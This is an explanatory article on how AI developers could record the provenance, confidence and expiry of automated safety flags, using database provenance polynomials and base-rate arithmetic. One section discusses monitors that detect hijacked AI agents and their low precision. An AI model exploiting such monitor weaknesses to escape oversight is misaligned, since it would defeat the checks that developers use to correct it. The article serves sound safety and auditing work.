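# Provenance, confidence and expiry for automated safety flags in AI oversight

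## What a safety flag is and where it goes

Companies that build and run large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), use automated tools to look for safety problems. These may include an answer that contains weapons instructions, an account whose owner is committing fraud, or an illegal image among the web pages collected for training. A flag is a stored record that an automated tool or a human reviewer judged an output, an account or an item of data to be a possible safety problem. A decision is what the company does because of one or more flags. It may block the answer, ban the account, tell the police, delete the data, or penalise a model during training.

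Flags can be wrong in very large numbers. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that its scans of training data flagged and reported 1,098,047 items as possible child abuse material in 2025, and that 99.60% of them were mistakes. Database researchers have long studied how to record where a computed result came from, how far to trust it, and what to do when one of its inputs turns out to be bad. Their methods might let people trace safety flags to their sources, give them less weight as they age, and challenge them. No AI developer appears to have publicly described a full system of this sort, so the evidence has to come from theory, experiments on parts of such a system, other fields that keep similar records, and documented failures.

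### The detectors

A detector is anything that raises a flag. The most common kind is the classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as "violence" or "harmless". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build one. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart without being given the policy itself. A newer kind of detector is a language model that receives the written policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks it. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. The reasoning model is also slow and costly to run, so the company often runs small, fast classifiers first and sends it only the content they pick out. For record-keeping, a traditional classifier's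 version number also identifies the policy, because the classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes. A reasoning model's version number doesn't, because the policy can be rewritten without changing the model.

Hash-matching detects files that someone has already identified. A hash is a short string computed from a file and used to recognize it. The detector computes the hash of each upload and compares it with a list of known hashes. In the United States, the main list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list, and by the end of 2025 the center shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. OpenAI also matches uploads against material that its own child safety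 team has flagged and against a library from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. Some hashes can match a picture even after small changes. The operator then has to choose how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and a loose setting produces false matches.

A third kind of detector is a model that monitors or grades another model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives examples from before and after release. Before release, models grade Claude's responses to test scenarios, with human review as a further check. After release, hierarchical summarization condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries for signs that an account is, for example, running an influence operation whose individual messages look innocent. Such a flag is based on a summary rather than directly on what the user wrote.

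Red-team tools attack a model by sending it prompts designed to draw out forbidden answers, and they record which attempts worked. A flag from one of these tools concerns the model's behaviour and may not involve a real user at all.

Together, these detectors flag outputs (here including users' prompts), accounts, and training data. Account flags usually build on earlier output flags. Training data flags are the least visible, because there is often no user who would learn of a mistake and complain. But they are not rare. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports in 2025 about CSAM found in AI training data.

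### Scores, errors and rare events

Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers is a typical example. For each text or image, it returns a true-or-false field named "flagged", along with a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, but it does not return the threshold.

In its documentation, OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence and warns that it will keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules built on the scores may need recalibration. It is safer to distinguish the score, which is whatever number the detector returns, from confidence, which is the estimated probability that the flag is correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the flags with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

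A false positive is a flag on something that is not a violation. OpenAI notes, for instance, that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if the refusal discusses the harmful subject. Precision is the share of raised flags that are correct, and the base rate is the share of all items examined that really are violations. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a classifier examines a million messages, of which 1,000 are violations (a base rate of 0.1%). It catches 900 of them, and it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which is 9,990. Precision is then

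900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8.3%,

so about eleven flags in twelve are wrong. Run the same classifier, with the same error rates, where one message in ten is a violation, and precision rises to about 91%. How far to trust a flag therefore depends on where the detector was running as well as on the detector.

### The stages of a flag

When a user asks a chatbot about a toxin, a classifier may score the message above its threshold and raise a flag. Some facts about the flag are easy to lose even at this point. According to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, a developer can name the detector by a dated version or by an alias ending in "latest". A log that holds only the alias will not show which model scored the message. Detectors may also run in series. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for Claude that marked 0.05% of queries for refusal in a month's trial on real traffic.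 A first-stage probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a second classifier. If the operator keeps only the final verdict, the first score and both thresholds are lost.

Developers can't rely on running a language model again to reproduce an earlier flag. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the code that the social network X has released, reports that older classifiers preserve a reproducible mapping from input to output, while annotations by the language model Grok do not. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can also alter the decision on the same content. To explain a flag later, a developer has to save the verdict, the reasons and the policy text when the detector raises the flag.

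The parts of a stored flag may have different lifetimes. For consumer accounts, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*). A score can therefore remain for five years after the conversation is deleted, and anyone who challenged it in that period would have to do so without the stored conversation. Flags can also be missing from the record. OpenAI's moderation service can return an error instead of scores, so the absence of a flag may mean either that a message was harmless or that it was never checked.

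Systems then combine flags. OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account that has recently made a high volume of requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology, and new activity of that kind extends the period. OpenAI says a notice of these checks is not in itself a finding that the user broke the rules. ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes open-source safety tools, documents a simpler scheme in which strikes against a user add up to a score, and a score of 5, for example, sends the user to manual review. The total does not show whether the points came from one grave violation or from several false positives by one bad classifier. The name of a rule can also matter, because in Osprey, ROOST's rules engine, renaming a rule after activation may change the results of searches through past data unless the operator has logged the old name elsewhere.

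At review, a person examines what automated systems flagged. OpenAI's reviewers assess flagged activity in context and may act on it, escalate it or dismiss it, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Reviewers' doubts tend to go unrecorded at this stage. On the review form described in ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*, the reviewer picks an incident type, a classification for each image and descriptive labels. The documentation lists no field for how sure the reviewer was, so a hesitant "yes" is recorded the same way as a certain one.

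Anthropic lists actions that range from mild to severe, including adding instructions that steer the model's reply, stopping the reply, issuing warnings and terminating the account. An action may also affect people who were not flagged. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business customer that does not send a separate identifier for each user may temporarily lose access for its whole organisation because of one user's flags. If OpenAI blocks an individual identifier over a high-confidence violation, it "cannot currently unblock" it, even if a later review finds that the flag was wrong.

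Some flags leave the company. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, which makes the reports available to the police. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. The reporting form is part of the problem. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the form's single "Generative AI" box for quite different things, including a newly generated image, a known image found in training data, and a text prompt asking for such material. The reporting interface also has no specific field for the identifier of a hash match, which a recipient would need to check the match against the list.

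Finally, flags feed back into training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. Flagged problems can also lead Anthropic to update its reward models, which score a model's outputs during training and so shape what it learns. If the training set includes only the text and the label, the next classifier learns from a false positive as if it were correct. The error is also hard to undo. For chats that users have agreed to share for training, Anthropic states that deletion keeps them out of future training but not out of models it has already trained.

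### What the record must hold

A flag is auditable only if someone who was not there can trace a decision back to the flags, detectors and rules behind it. The flag's provenance is the record that makes this possible. The nearest published design for language models, from Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian's *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), is a chronological log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so that any later alteration shows. Logged events include a guardrail triggering and an incident opening or closing. For incidents, the log should also show who triaged the problem, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. The core fields cover the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. They do not include confidence or expiry, though a free-form "details" field could hold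 both.

The weight of a decaying flag, meaning how much it counts towards a decision at a given time, must also fall as the flag ages or drop to zero when it expires. Some tools already support expiry. For example, a sample rule for Osprey, also from ROOST, gives an account a label that expires after seven days. An expired flag can stay in the log for auditors without counting against the user.

Contesting a flag means challenging the flag itself, its link to a particular person, or the rule that turned flags into a decision. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people who contest automated moderation need consistent explanations tied to specific policy rules. The record must also change when a challenge succeeds. Withdrawing a flag casts doubt on every decision that used it, because the flag was wrong and should never have counted, whereas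 an expired flag was properly counted until it expired.

Put together, these demands lead to eight fields.

| Field | What it holds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The output, account or data item, in the exact version examined | The flag sticks to an edited text or to the wrong user |
| Detector and version | Name, dated version and threshold, or the reviewer's role | Nobody can find the other flags that a faulty release raised |
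| Evidence | The item or a protected copy, the list entry it matched, any stated reasons | A challenger has nothing to examine |
| Policy version | The wording in force at the time | Reviewers apply today's rule to last year's conduct |
| Confidence | The estimated probability that the flag is correct, beside the raw score | Weak and strong flags count alike |
| Date | When the detector or reviewer raised the flag | Nobody can compute its age |
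| Expiry | The date or event after which it no longer counts | It counts for ever |
| Status | Open, confirmed, contested, dismissed, expired or withdrawn | A flag known to be wrong stays in use |

### An example account

A database would store flags in a table, which is a set of rows that share the same columns. Each flag would be a row, and each of its fields a column. A query is an instruction that computes a new table from existing ones, such as "list the accounts to restrict", which would use the table of flags. One account might have four rows in that table.

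| Row | What it records |
|---|---|
| c1 | A classifier flag on the account |
| c2 | A second classifier flag on the account |
| h | A hash match on a file the user uploaded |
| r | A reviewer's confirmation of that hash match |

The rule restricts an account that has both classifier flags, or a hash match confirmed by a reviewer:

restrict if (c1 and c2) or (h and r).

With all four rows in place, the account meets the rule in two ways, but the query returns only the account's name. Suppose the developer finds a fault in the classifier and withdraws c1. The restriction still stands because h and r are enough to support it. If the owner of the hash list then removes the entry as an error, h is no longer valid and r has nothing to confirm, so the restriction has no support. A company that stored only the word "restricted" would have no way to notice. The rule itself also has a weakness, because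 it would accept as c1 and c2 two flags that the same classifier raised on the same message.

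## How database theory traces a decision back to its flags

The query on the example account lost the reasons for the restriction. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) noted in *Data Provenance*, a set of lecture slides, that the record of where an item came from typically disappears as people copy and transform databases. Researchers have since worked out several ways to keep that record, which differ in how much they store about each result. The choice determines whether the company can tell what should happen to the example account's restriction when one of the flags behind it turns out to be wrong.

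### Lineage, why-provenance and how-provenance

The simplest record is lineage, the set of input rows that contributed to a result. The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) credits Cui and colleagues with one of the first formal definitions. The lineage of the restriction on the example account is {c1, c2, h, r}, which are the two classifier flags, the hash match and the reviewer's confirmation.

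Suppose a second company restricts an account only if all four rows are present. Its restriction has the same lineage as the first company's. If both companies withdraw c1, the first company's restriction is still supported, but the second's is not. Neither company could work this out from the lineage alone.

Why-provenance solves this problem by grouping the rows into witnesses, which are sets of input rows that are each enough to produce the result. Buneman, Khanna and Tan's *Why and Where* (2001) introduced the idea. The first company's restriction has two witnesses, {c1, c2} and {h, r}, and the second company's has one, {c1, c2, h, r}. The same paper defined where-provenance, which tracks the cell a query copied a value from. If a police referral contains an email address, where-provenance would show whether the address came from the flag or from the account's registration details. That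 matters to someone who says the flag belongs to a different person.

How-provenance goes further and records how the query combined the rows. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial in which each input row is a variable, · means that the query used rows together, and + means that it had alternatives. For the example account the polynomial is

c1·c2 + h·r.

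The original papers use terms inconsistently. Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the flat set of contributing rows, which Cheney and colleagues call "lineage", while later work mostly reserves "why-provenance" for sets of witnesses. Researchers have also used "lineage" for three different structures, which Tannen (2017) lists in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*.

### Annotated tables

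The polynomial comes from running the query on an annotated relation, which is a table whose rows each carry a label. The label 0 marks a row that is absent. When a query joins two rows, it multiplies their labels. When it merges two tables or drops columns, it combines any identical rows into one and adds their labels.

For this to work the labels must form a commutative semiring. This is a set with two operations, + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obey the following laws for all a, b and c in the set:

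- a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and a + 0 = a
- a·b = b·a, (a·b)·c = a·(b·c), and a·1 = a
- a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c
- a·0 = 0

The whole numbers from 0 upwards obey these laws. So do the values true and false, with "or" as + and "and" as ·. The definition doesn't require subtraction, which causes problems later. Green and colleagues prove that the standard equivalences between queries carry over to annotated tables exactly when the labels form a commutative semiring. This matters in practice because database software reorders queries for speed, and labels that broke the laws could change with the order the software picked.

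The query builds the example account's polynomial in three steps. First, it joins the two classifier flags and labels the result c1·c2. Next, it joins the hash match to the reviewer's confirmation and labels that result h·r. Finally, it merges the two results and keeps only the account's name, which leaves one row labeled c1·c2 + h·r.

Polynomials can also expose mistakes in a rule. Suppose the engineer who wrote the first half joined the table of classifier flags to itself and forgot to require two different rows. The label for that half becomes

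(c1 + c2)·(c1 + c2) = c1² + 2·c1·c2 + c2².

The term c1² means the rule used the same flag twice, so one classifier flag would be enough to restrict the account. The three kinds of record differ in how much of this they show.

| Record | Correct rule | Rule with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {c1, c2, h, r} | {c1, c2, h, r} |
| Why-provenance | {c1, c2}, {h, r} | {c1}, {c2}, {c1, c2}, {h, r} |
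| How-provenance | c1·c2 + h·r | c1² + 2·c1·c2 + c2² + h·r |

However, sensitivity to a rule's wording means that provenance can change even when the results don't. Cheney and colleagues give an example of two queries that always return the same rows but have different witnesses and polynomials. Only the minimal witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness, are sure to stay the same. A company that tidies up its rules without changing their effect may therefore find that its new polynomials don't match the old ones. It should compare the minimal witnesses to check that decisions still rest on the same flags.

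### Withdrawing a flag

To withdraw a flag, the company sets its variable to 0 and simplifies. With c1 = 0, the polynomial becomes 0·c2 + h·r, which is h·r, and the restriction stands. If the company then also sets h = 0, the polynomial becomes 0·r, which is 0, and the restriction falls. Working out which results lose their support in this way is called deletion propagation. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, point out that the calculation updates the provenance along with the result. After the first withdrawal, the company knows that the restriction stands and that it now depends entirely on one hash match and one reviewer.

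The variables can be finer than whole flags. A classifier flag needs both a message and a particular release of the classifier, so a company could write c1 as d·m1 and c2 as d·m2, where d stands for the release and m1 and m2 for the messages. The polynomial is then

d²·m1·m2 + h·r.

If the release proves faulty, setting d to 0 withdraws every flag the release raised, on this account and all others. The finer version also shows the weakness in the example rule. If both classifier flags came from one message, the first term would be d²·m², and an auditor could search for terms of this form.

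Setting a variable to 0 doesn't erase the flag or the polynomial, so the company can reverse a mistaken withdrawal. *TOKI* (2026) applies the same kind of annotation to the stored memory of language-model agents, so a fact can still be recovered after a newer one replaces it.

Companies edit their tables of flags as well as query them, and a bad edit can do as much damage as a bad flag. *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries* (Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch, 2020) assigns a variable to each edit as well as each flag. Suppose a script p moves flags f1 and f3 from two old categories into a new one, where they become a single row labelled (f1 + f3)·p. Setting p to 0 removes that row and restores the originals, which shows what the table would have contained if nobody had run the script. The method covers only edits that select rows by comparing their columns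 with fixed values.

### One polynomial, several later questions

Deletion is one of many uses of a stored polynomial. The central theorem of Green and colleagues concerns queries that only select rows, drop columns, join tables and merge tables. In terms of flags, these are rules made of "and" and "or". Take any such query q, any commutative semiring K, and a table R whose rows carry labels from K. Let R̄ be the same table with a separate variable on each row, and let Eval be the step that replaces each variable with its label from K. Then

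q(R) = Eval(q(R̄)).

A company can run the rule once, store the polynomial, and put in the labels later. The answer will be the same as if it had run the rule with those labels from the start, so it doesn't need to know in advance what an auditor will ask. An auditor might ask the following three questions about the example account.

| Question | + becomes | · becomes | Labels for c1, c2, h, r | Answer |
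|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the restriction stand if the auditor distrusts the hash list? | or | and | true, true, false, true | true |
| In how many ways does the account meet the rule? | plus | times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| What clearance does someone need to see sufficient grounds? | the lower level | the higher level | confidential, confidential, secret, confidential | confidential |

The access-rights calculation could be useful in an appeal. Someone with confidential clearance can see both classifier flags, which are enough to justify the restriction without revealing anything about the hash list. If the company withdraws c1, the result changes to "secret", and the same person can no longer see enough to justify the decision.

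Counting the ways a rule was met can overstate the independent evidence, because two of them may share a detector or a message. Tannen also calculates confidence from a polynomial by multiplying the scores within each term and taking the largest product. This gives the score of the best single derivation, which is not in general the probability that the result is correct.

### Rules that count

Many moderation rules use thresholds, such as "review the account if it has at least three flags". A rule like this can be rewritten with "and" and "or" by listing every group of three flags that would satisfy it. With twenty flags there are

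(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

groups, so the polynomial has 1,140 terms. Larger groups add nothing, since each contains a group of three that is already enough. A computer can easily store 1,140 terms, but the number grows quickly. "Ten flags out of a hundred" would need about 17 trillion.

Totals are harder to trace. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that no scheme that labels only the rows of a result with semiring labels can handle sums, maximums or minimums while meeting two reasonable conditions. The scheme must agree with ordinary results on ordinary tables, and it must let the company put in labels later without changing the answer.

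Their proof for the maximum uses an account with a flag x of severity 10 and a flag y of severity 20, and a query that reports the highest severity. If the company withdraws y, the answer is 10, so the annotated result needs a row for "10" with some label made from x and y. That label must be true when only x stands and false when both flags stand, because the highest severity is then 20. But in an expression made only from "and" and "or", changing an input from false to true can never change the result from true to false, so no suitable label exists.

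Their solution is to put provenance inside the value as well as on the row. Suppose c1 and c2 carry two penalty points each and h carries three, and an account goes to manual review at five points. The database stores the total as a formal expression and keeps the comparison as a symbol in the row's label:

[c1⊗2 + c2⊗2 + h⊗3 ≥ 5].

Here c1⊗2 means "two points, if c1 stands". With all three flags, the total is 7. If the company withdraws c1, the total falls to 5, which is still enough for review. If it withdraws h instead, the total falls to 4 and the account no longer qualifies. The expression has one term per flag, so "three out of twenty" needs twenty terms, whereas the polynomial needed 1,140.

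Amsterdamer and colleagues show that sums need labels that keep count, such as whole numbers. In a semiring of true and false, true + true is just true, so two flags worth two points each count as one flag worth two points. Maximums and minimums also work with true and false.

For years the symbolic comparison was also a practical obstacle, because software could display it but often couldn't calculate with it. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, give it a value. They consider every possible subset of the flags, suppose that those flags are present and the others absent, and check whether the count meets the threshold. Then they add up the labels of the subsets that pass. For "at least two of x1, x2 and x3", with labels that are true or false, the result simplifies to

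x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3,

as one would hope. For a fixed threshold on a count, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of flags. For rules about totals in general, deciding whether a result has any support at all is NP-complete, so a method that is always fast is unlikely to exist. The researchers built their approach into ProvSQL, an open-source extension to the PostgreSQL database, and tried it on 1.57 million objects that a neural network had detected in photographs. That is fairly close to a table of automated flags, and the queries took less than a second.

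### Rules with exceptions

"Restrict the account unless the user is verified" requires a kind of subtraction, and the choice of subtraction affects who gets restricted. The usual candidate, monus, defines a − b as the smallest label that gives at least a when added to b. For whole numbers, this is ordinary subtraction that stops at 0. If the example account meets the rule in two ways and the user has one verification record, monus gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the account stays restricted because the verification cancels only one of the two grounds.

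Amsterdamer and colleagues' work on totals leads to a different subtraction that suits this rule better. It treats the exception as a condition. If v is the user's verification record, the label is

(c1·c2 + h·r)·[v = 0].

The bracket equals 1 if there is no valid verification and 0 if there is one, so a verified user is exempt however many grounds there are. With this exception, withdrawing a record can impose a restriction, as happens when the company discovers that the verification was fraudulent and sets v to 0. Under rules made only of "and" and "or", withdrawals can only lift restrictions. A company that uses exceptions therefore has to check for users who are newly restricted as well as users it should release.

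No definition of subtraction works well for every semiring. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011) lists five identities that hold for subtraction on ordinary tables. The first four leave only one possible definition of subtraction for a given semiring. For some useful semirings, that definition violates the fifth identity, a·(b − c) = a·b − a·c.

Access levels are one such case. Suppose a rule needs a top-secret review and a secret flag, unless there is a top-secret exemption. If the query subtracts the exemption before joining the review, staff with top-secret clearance can see the decision. If it joins first, the decision's label is 0, which means nobody can see it. The two queries are equivalent on an ordinary table.

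The theory is also easy to get wrong. The 2011 paper classed provenance polynomials among the semirings that satisfy the fifth identity. Sen and colleagues proved that these polynomials don't satisfy it, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Tannen said in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information, which includes explaining why a result is missing. An auditor who asks why no detector flagged a dangerous account needs this kind of explanation.

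### Rules that depend on other decisions

Some rules spread from one account to another. Suppose a company restricts any account that shares a payment card with a restricted account. Account A has a flag a of its own, and a shared card l links it to account B. The labels of the two accounts then depend on each other:

A = a + l·B and B = l·A.

Repeatedly substituting the second equation into the first gives the infinite sum A = a + a·l² + a·l⁴ + …. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for Datalog, a language for rules that can refer to their own results. If the labels count derivations, the totals are infinite. One remedy, used by the Datalog engine Soufflé, is to keep only the shortest derivations. Another is to exclude any derivation in which a fact helps to support itself. Either way, the labels become A = a and B =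 a·l.

Every term contains the flag a, so withdrawing a clears both accounts. If a company stored only the most recent reason for each restriction, A could stay restricted because of B, and B because of A, long after the company had withdrawn a.

### Where the algebra stops

All of this treats c1 as a variable with no internal structure. Algebraic provenance works for a database query because the query consists of known steps, each of which uses rows jointly or as alternatives. A neural classifier instead passes the whole message through layers of learned numerical weights and returns a score, and nothing in that calculation corresponds to "this word and that word" or "this phrase or that one". Algebraic provenance can therefore trace a decision back to the classifier's flag, but not to particular words in the message.

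A developer can make more of a decision traceable by breaking one large judgement into smaller ones. *SemTree* (2026) turns a written rule into a tree of separate conditions, each of which a language model judges. A reviewer can then trace a wrong decision to the condition that failed. In one test, adding an explicit exemption to the tree removed most of the false positives from a moderation clause. The reviewer can inspect the conditions and the path between them, but still can't see how the model judged each condition.

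Asking the model which parts of a text led to its answer is not a reliable substitute. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) had three older models list the sentences behind their answers to questions about documents. They then gave each model only those sentences and asked the question again. The answer stayed the same in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

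Their own tool, BLIP, looks for a passage that passes this test by construction. It reruns the model on smaller and smaller parts of the text until removing any further sentence would change the answer. Such a passage would give someone contesting a flag something specific to examine. It could also mislead, because the shortest passage that still triggers a flag for weapons instructions may leave out the sentence showing that it comes from a novel. The developer would do best to run the search when the model raises the flag, while the verdict can still be reproduced.

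For the step from message to flag, a developer can do little more than record the circumstances. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model for this called PROV. It describes history using entities (things), activities (what happened to them) and agents (who or what was responsible). For c1, the entities would be the message, the policy text and the flag itself. The activity would be the classifier's run, with its time and threshold, and the agent would be the dated release of the classifier. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV in a similar way for formal safety and compliance arguments drafted with the help of a language model. This lets an auditor look up which version of the model produced a passage, what evidence supports it, and which person approved it.

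PROV and the polynomial can work together if c1 is also the flag's identifier in the PROV record. When a release turns out to be faulty, the developer searches the PROV records for every flag that release raised, sets those variables to 0, and sees which decisions no longer have support. This would still leave gaps. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues that a provenance model describes where an object came from and what was done to it, but is not a record of a particular decision, which would also need to include, for example, who had the authority to decide, how long the decision lasts and how to challenge it.

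Provenance also can't establish that a flag is correct. The polynomial c1·c2 + h·r is the same for a fraudster and an innocent user until somebody finds an error and withdraws a flag. Even a perfect provenance record would not by itself have shown Amazon that its reports from training data were mostly mistaken. Once someone had found the cause, though, they could have used the record to identify the affected reports and any later decisions that relied on them.

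## How confidence in flags combines into confidence in a decision

The polynomial for the example account, c1·c2 + h·r, shows which flags support the restriction, but not how likely they are to be right. To estimate that, the company needs a confidence for each flag and a way to combine the confidences, both of which are easy to get wrong.

### Scores, probabilities and severity

Raw scores can mean different things, even in two versions of the same monitor. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a monitor that reads the record of an AI agent's actions and asks a language model whether each one pursues a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3, a session's score was the highest probability the model gave to the answer "true" at any step, while with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was the number of steps the model flagged.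 The same session could score 0.9 with Llama and 3 with Claude, and neither number is the chance that someone hijacked the agent. To estimate that chance, a company has to check a sample of sessions with similar scores and count the real hijacks.

Severity, meaning how much harm the violation would do if the flag is correct, is separate from confidence. Multiplying the two loses information. A flag with severity 10 and confidence 0.09 scores 0.9, as does a flag with severity 1 and confidence 0.9. The first probably calls for a quick look by a person, while the second might justify an automatic penalty. Penalty points have the same problem. If a hash match carries three points and a classifier flag two, a reviewer can't tell whether the match is more reliable or the offence is worse.

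### The base rate

If π is the base rate, t is the share of violations that a detector catches, and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, then

precision = π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f).

Suppose one item in 10,000 is a violation, and a detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. In a million items there are 100 violations, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless items. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 99 / (99 + 1,000), or about 9%.

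Catching every violation would leave precision at about 9%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance.

The same problem affects detectors for AI agents. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many harmless sessions were difficult cases. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) raises a similar problem for datasets built from a detector's flags, because the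 usual methods for correcting such labels assume that accuracy stays the same across pools of data.

Often nobody knows the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions by other models, assumes 8%. That is the rate of malicious queries from users, used as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models. The paper counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. At an 8% base rate, a monitor that only just passes would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If the true base rate were one in 10,000, about 0.3% of that monitor's flags would be right.

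Adding detectors doesn't necessarily help. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a combination of several detectors of AI-generated images with one of those detectors alone. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector's precision was 57% and the combination's was 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

### Two numbers for one restriction

Suppose the company has reasonable estimates for the example account. The classifier flags are correct with probability c1 = 0.7 and c2 = 0.6, the hash match with probability h = 0.5, and the reviewer's confirmation is sound with probability r = 0.9. The two derivations, meaning the two ways in which the account meets the rule, then have probabilities

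c1·c2 = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and h·r = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45,

if the flags are independent.

One way to combine them is Tannen's method of taking the larger product, 0.45. Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, call the semiring behind this method the Viterbi semiring. The other way is to work out the probability that at least one derivation holds:

1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.68.

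| Question | With all flags | After withdrawing c1 |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the best single case for the restriction? | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| How likely is it that at least one case is sound? | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The first number is useful in an appeal where the company has to defend the restriction on one ground. From the second, the company can estimate that about 32 out of 100 similar restrictions have no sound basis. A company that tracked only the first would see no change when it withdrew c1, although the restriction had lost one of its two supports. Adding 0.42 and 0.45 would double-count the cases where both derivations hold, and with larger inputs the total could exceed 1.

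Neither number is the probability that the user deserves the restriction. All four flags could be correct under a badly written rule.

### When flags share a source

The figure of 0.68 depends on the flags being right or wrong independently. Suppose instead that both classifier flags came from the same release of the classifier, that the release is sound with probability 0.8, and that neither flag is right if it is faulty. For c1 and c2 to keep their overall probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, they must be right with probabilities 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 and 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 when the release is sound. The chance that at least one is right is then

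0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.25) = 0.775.

If the flags' errors were independent, the chance that at least one flag is right would be 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. The chance that both are wrong is 22.5%, nearly twice the 12% that the company would have expected.

A company that restricts accounts when either flag is raised would therefore be overconfident. Under the example rule, which requires both flags, it would be underconfident. Both flags are right with probability 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.525 instead of 0.42, which raises the overall figure from 0.68 to 0.74. The company can't correct for shared sources by lowering every number slightly, because the direction of the error depends on the rule.

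The company can detect the problem from provenance if it stores the finer polynomial, d²·m1·m2 + h·r, where d² shows that both classifier flags depend on the same release. The software then has to count d only once, because the release is either sound for both flags or faulty for both. Multiplying by 0.8 twice would give the wrong answer of 0.42 again.

The company has to set this up deliberately. ProvSQL, a database extension, treats all input rows as independent unless the user models the correlations with queries, according to *Probabilities*, part of its manual. A company could keep classifier releases in their own table and build each flag by joining a message to a release, so that every flag from that release carries d. This would still miss any dependence that nobody recorded. For example, two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled examples may both wrongly flag messages from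 a novelist who writes about poisonings.

### Why probability needs a second step

No choice of + and · makes a semiring of plain numbers give the right probability every time. Two flags that are each right with probability 0.5 are both right with probability 0.25 if they are independent, 0.5 if one is right exactly when the other is, and 0 if they are never right together. The · operation uses only the two individual probabilities, so it must give the same answer in all three cases.

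Even when inputs are independent, results computed from them may not be, because they can share a source. Benjelloun, Das Sarma and colleagues (2006), in *ULDBs*, give an example using a small crime database. Amy saw an Acura near the crime with confidence 0.8, Betty saw one with confidence 0.4, and Hank drives an Acura with confidence 0.6. If the query merges the two sightings first, the chance of at least one is 0.88, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.528 as the confidence that Hank is a suspect. If the query joins each sighting to Hank's car first, the results are 0.48 and 0.24. Merging those as if they were independent gives 0.6048, which is wrong because both depend on the same record of Hank's car. This way of merging breaks the law a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. The Viterbi semiring merges by taking the larger number, which obeys that law, so it gives the same result in either order.

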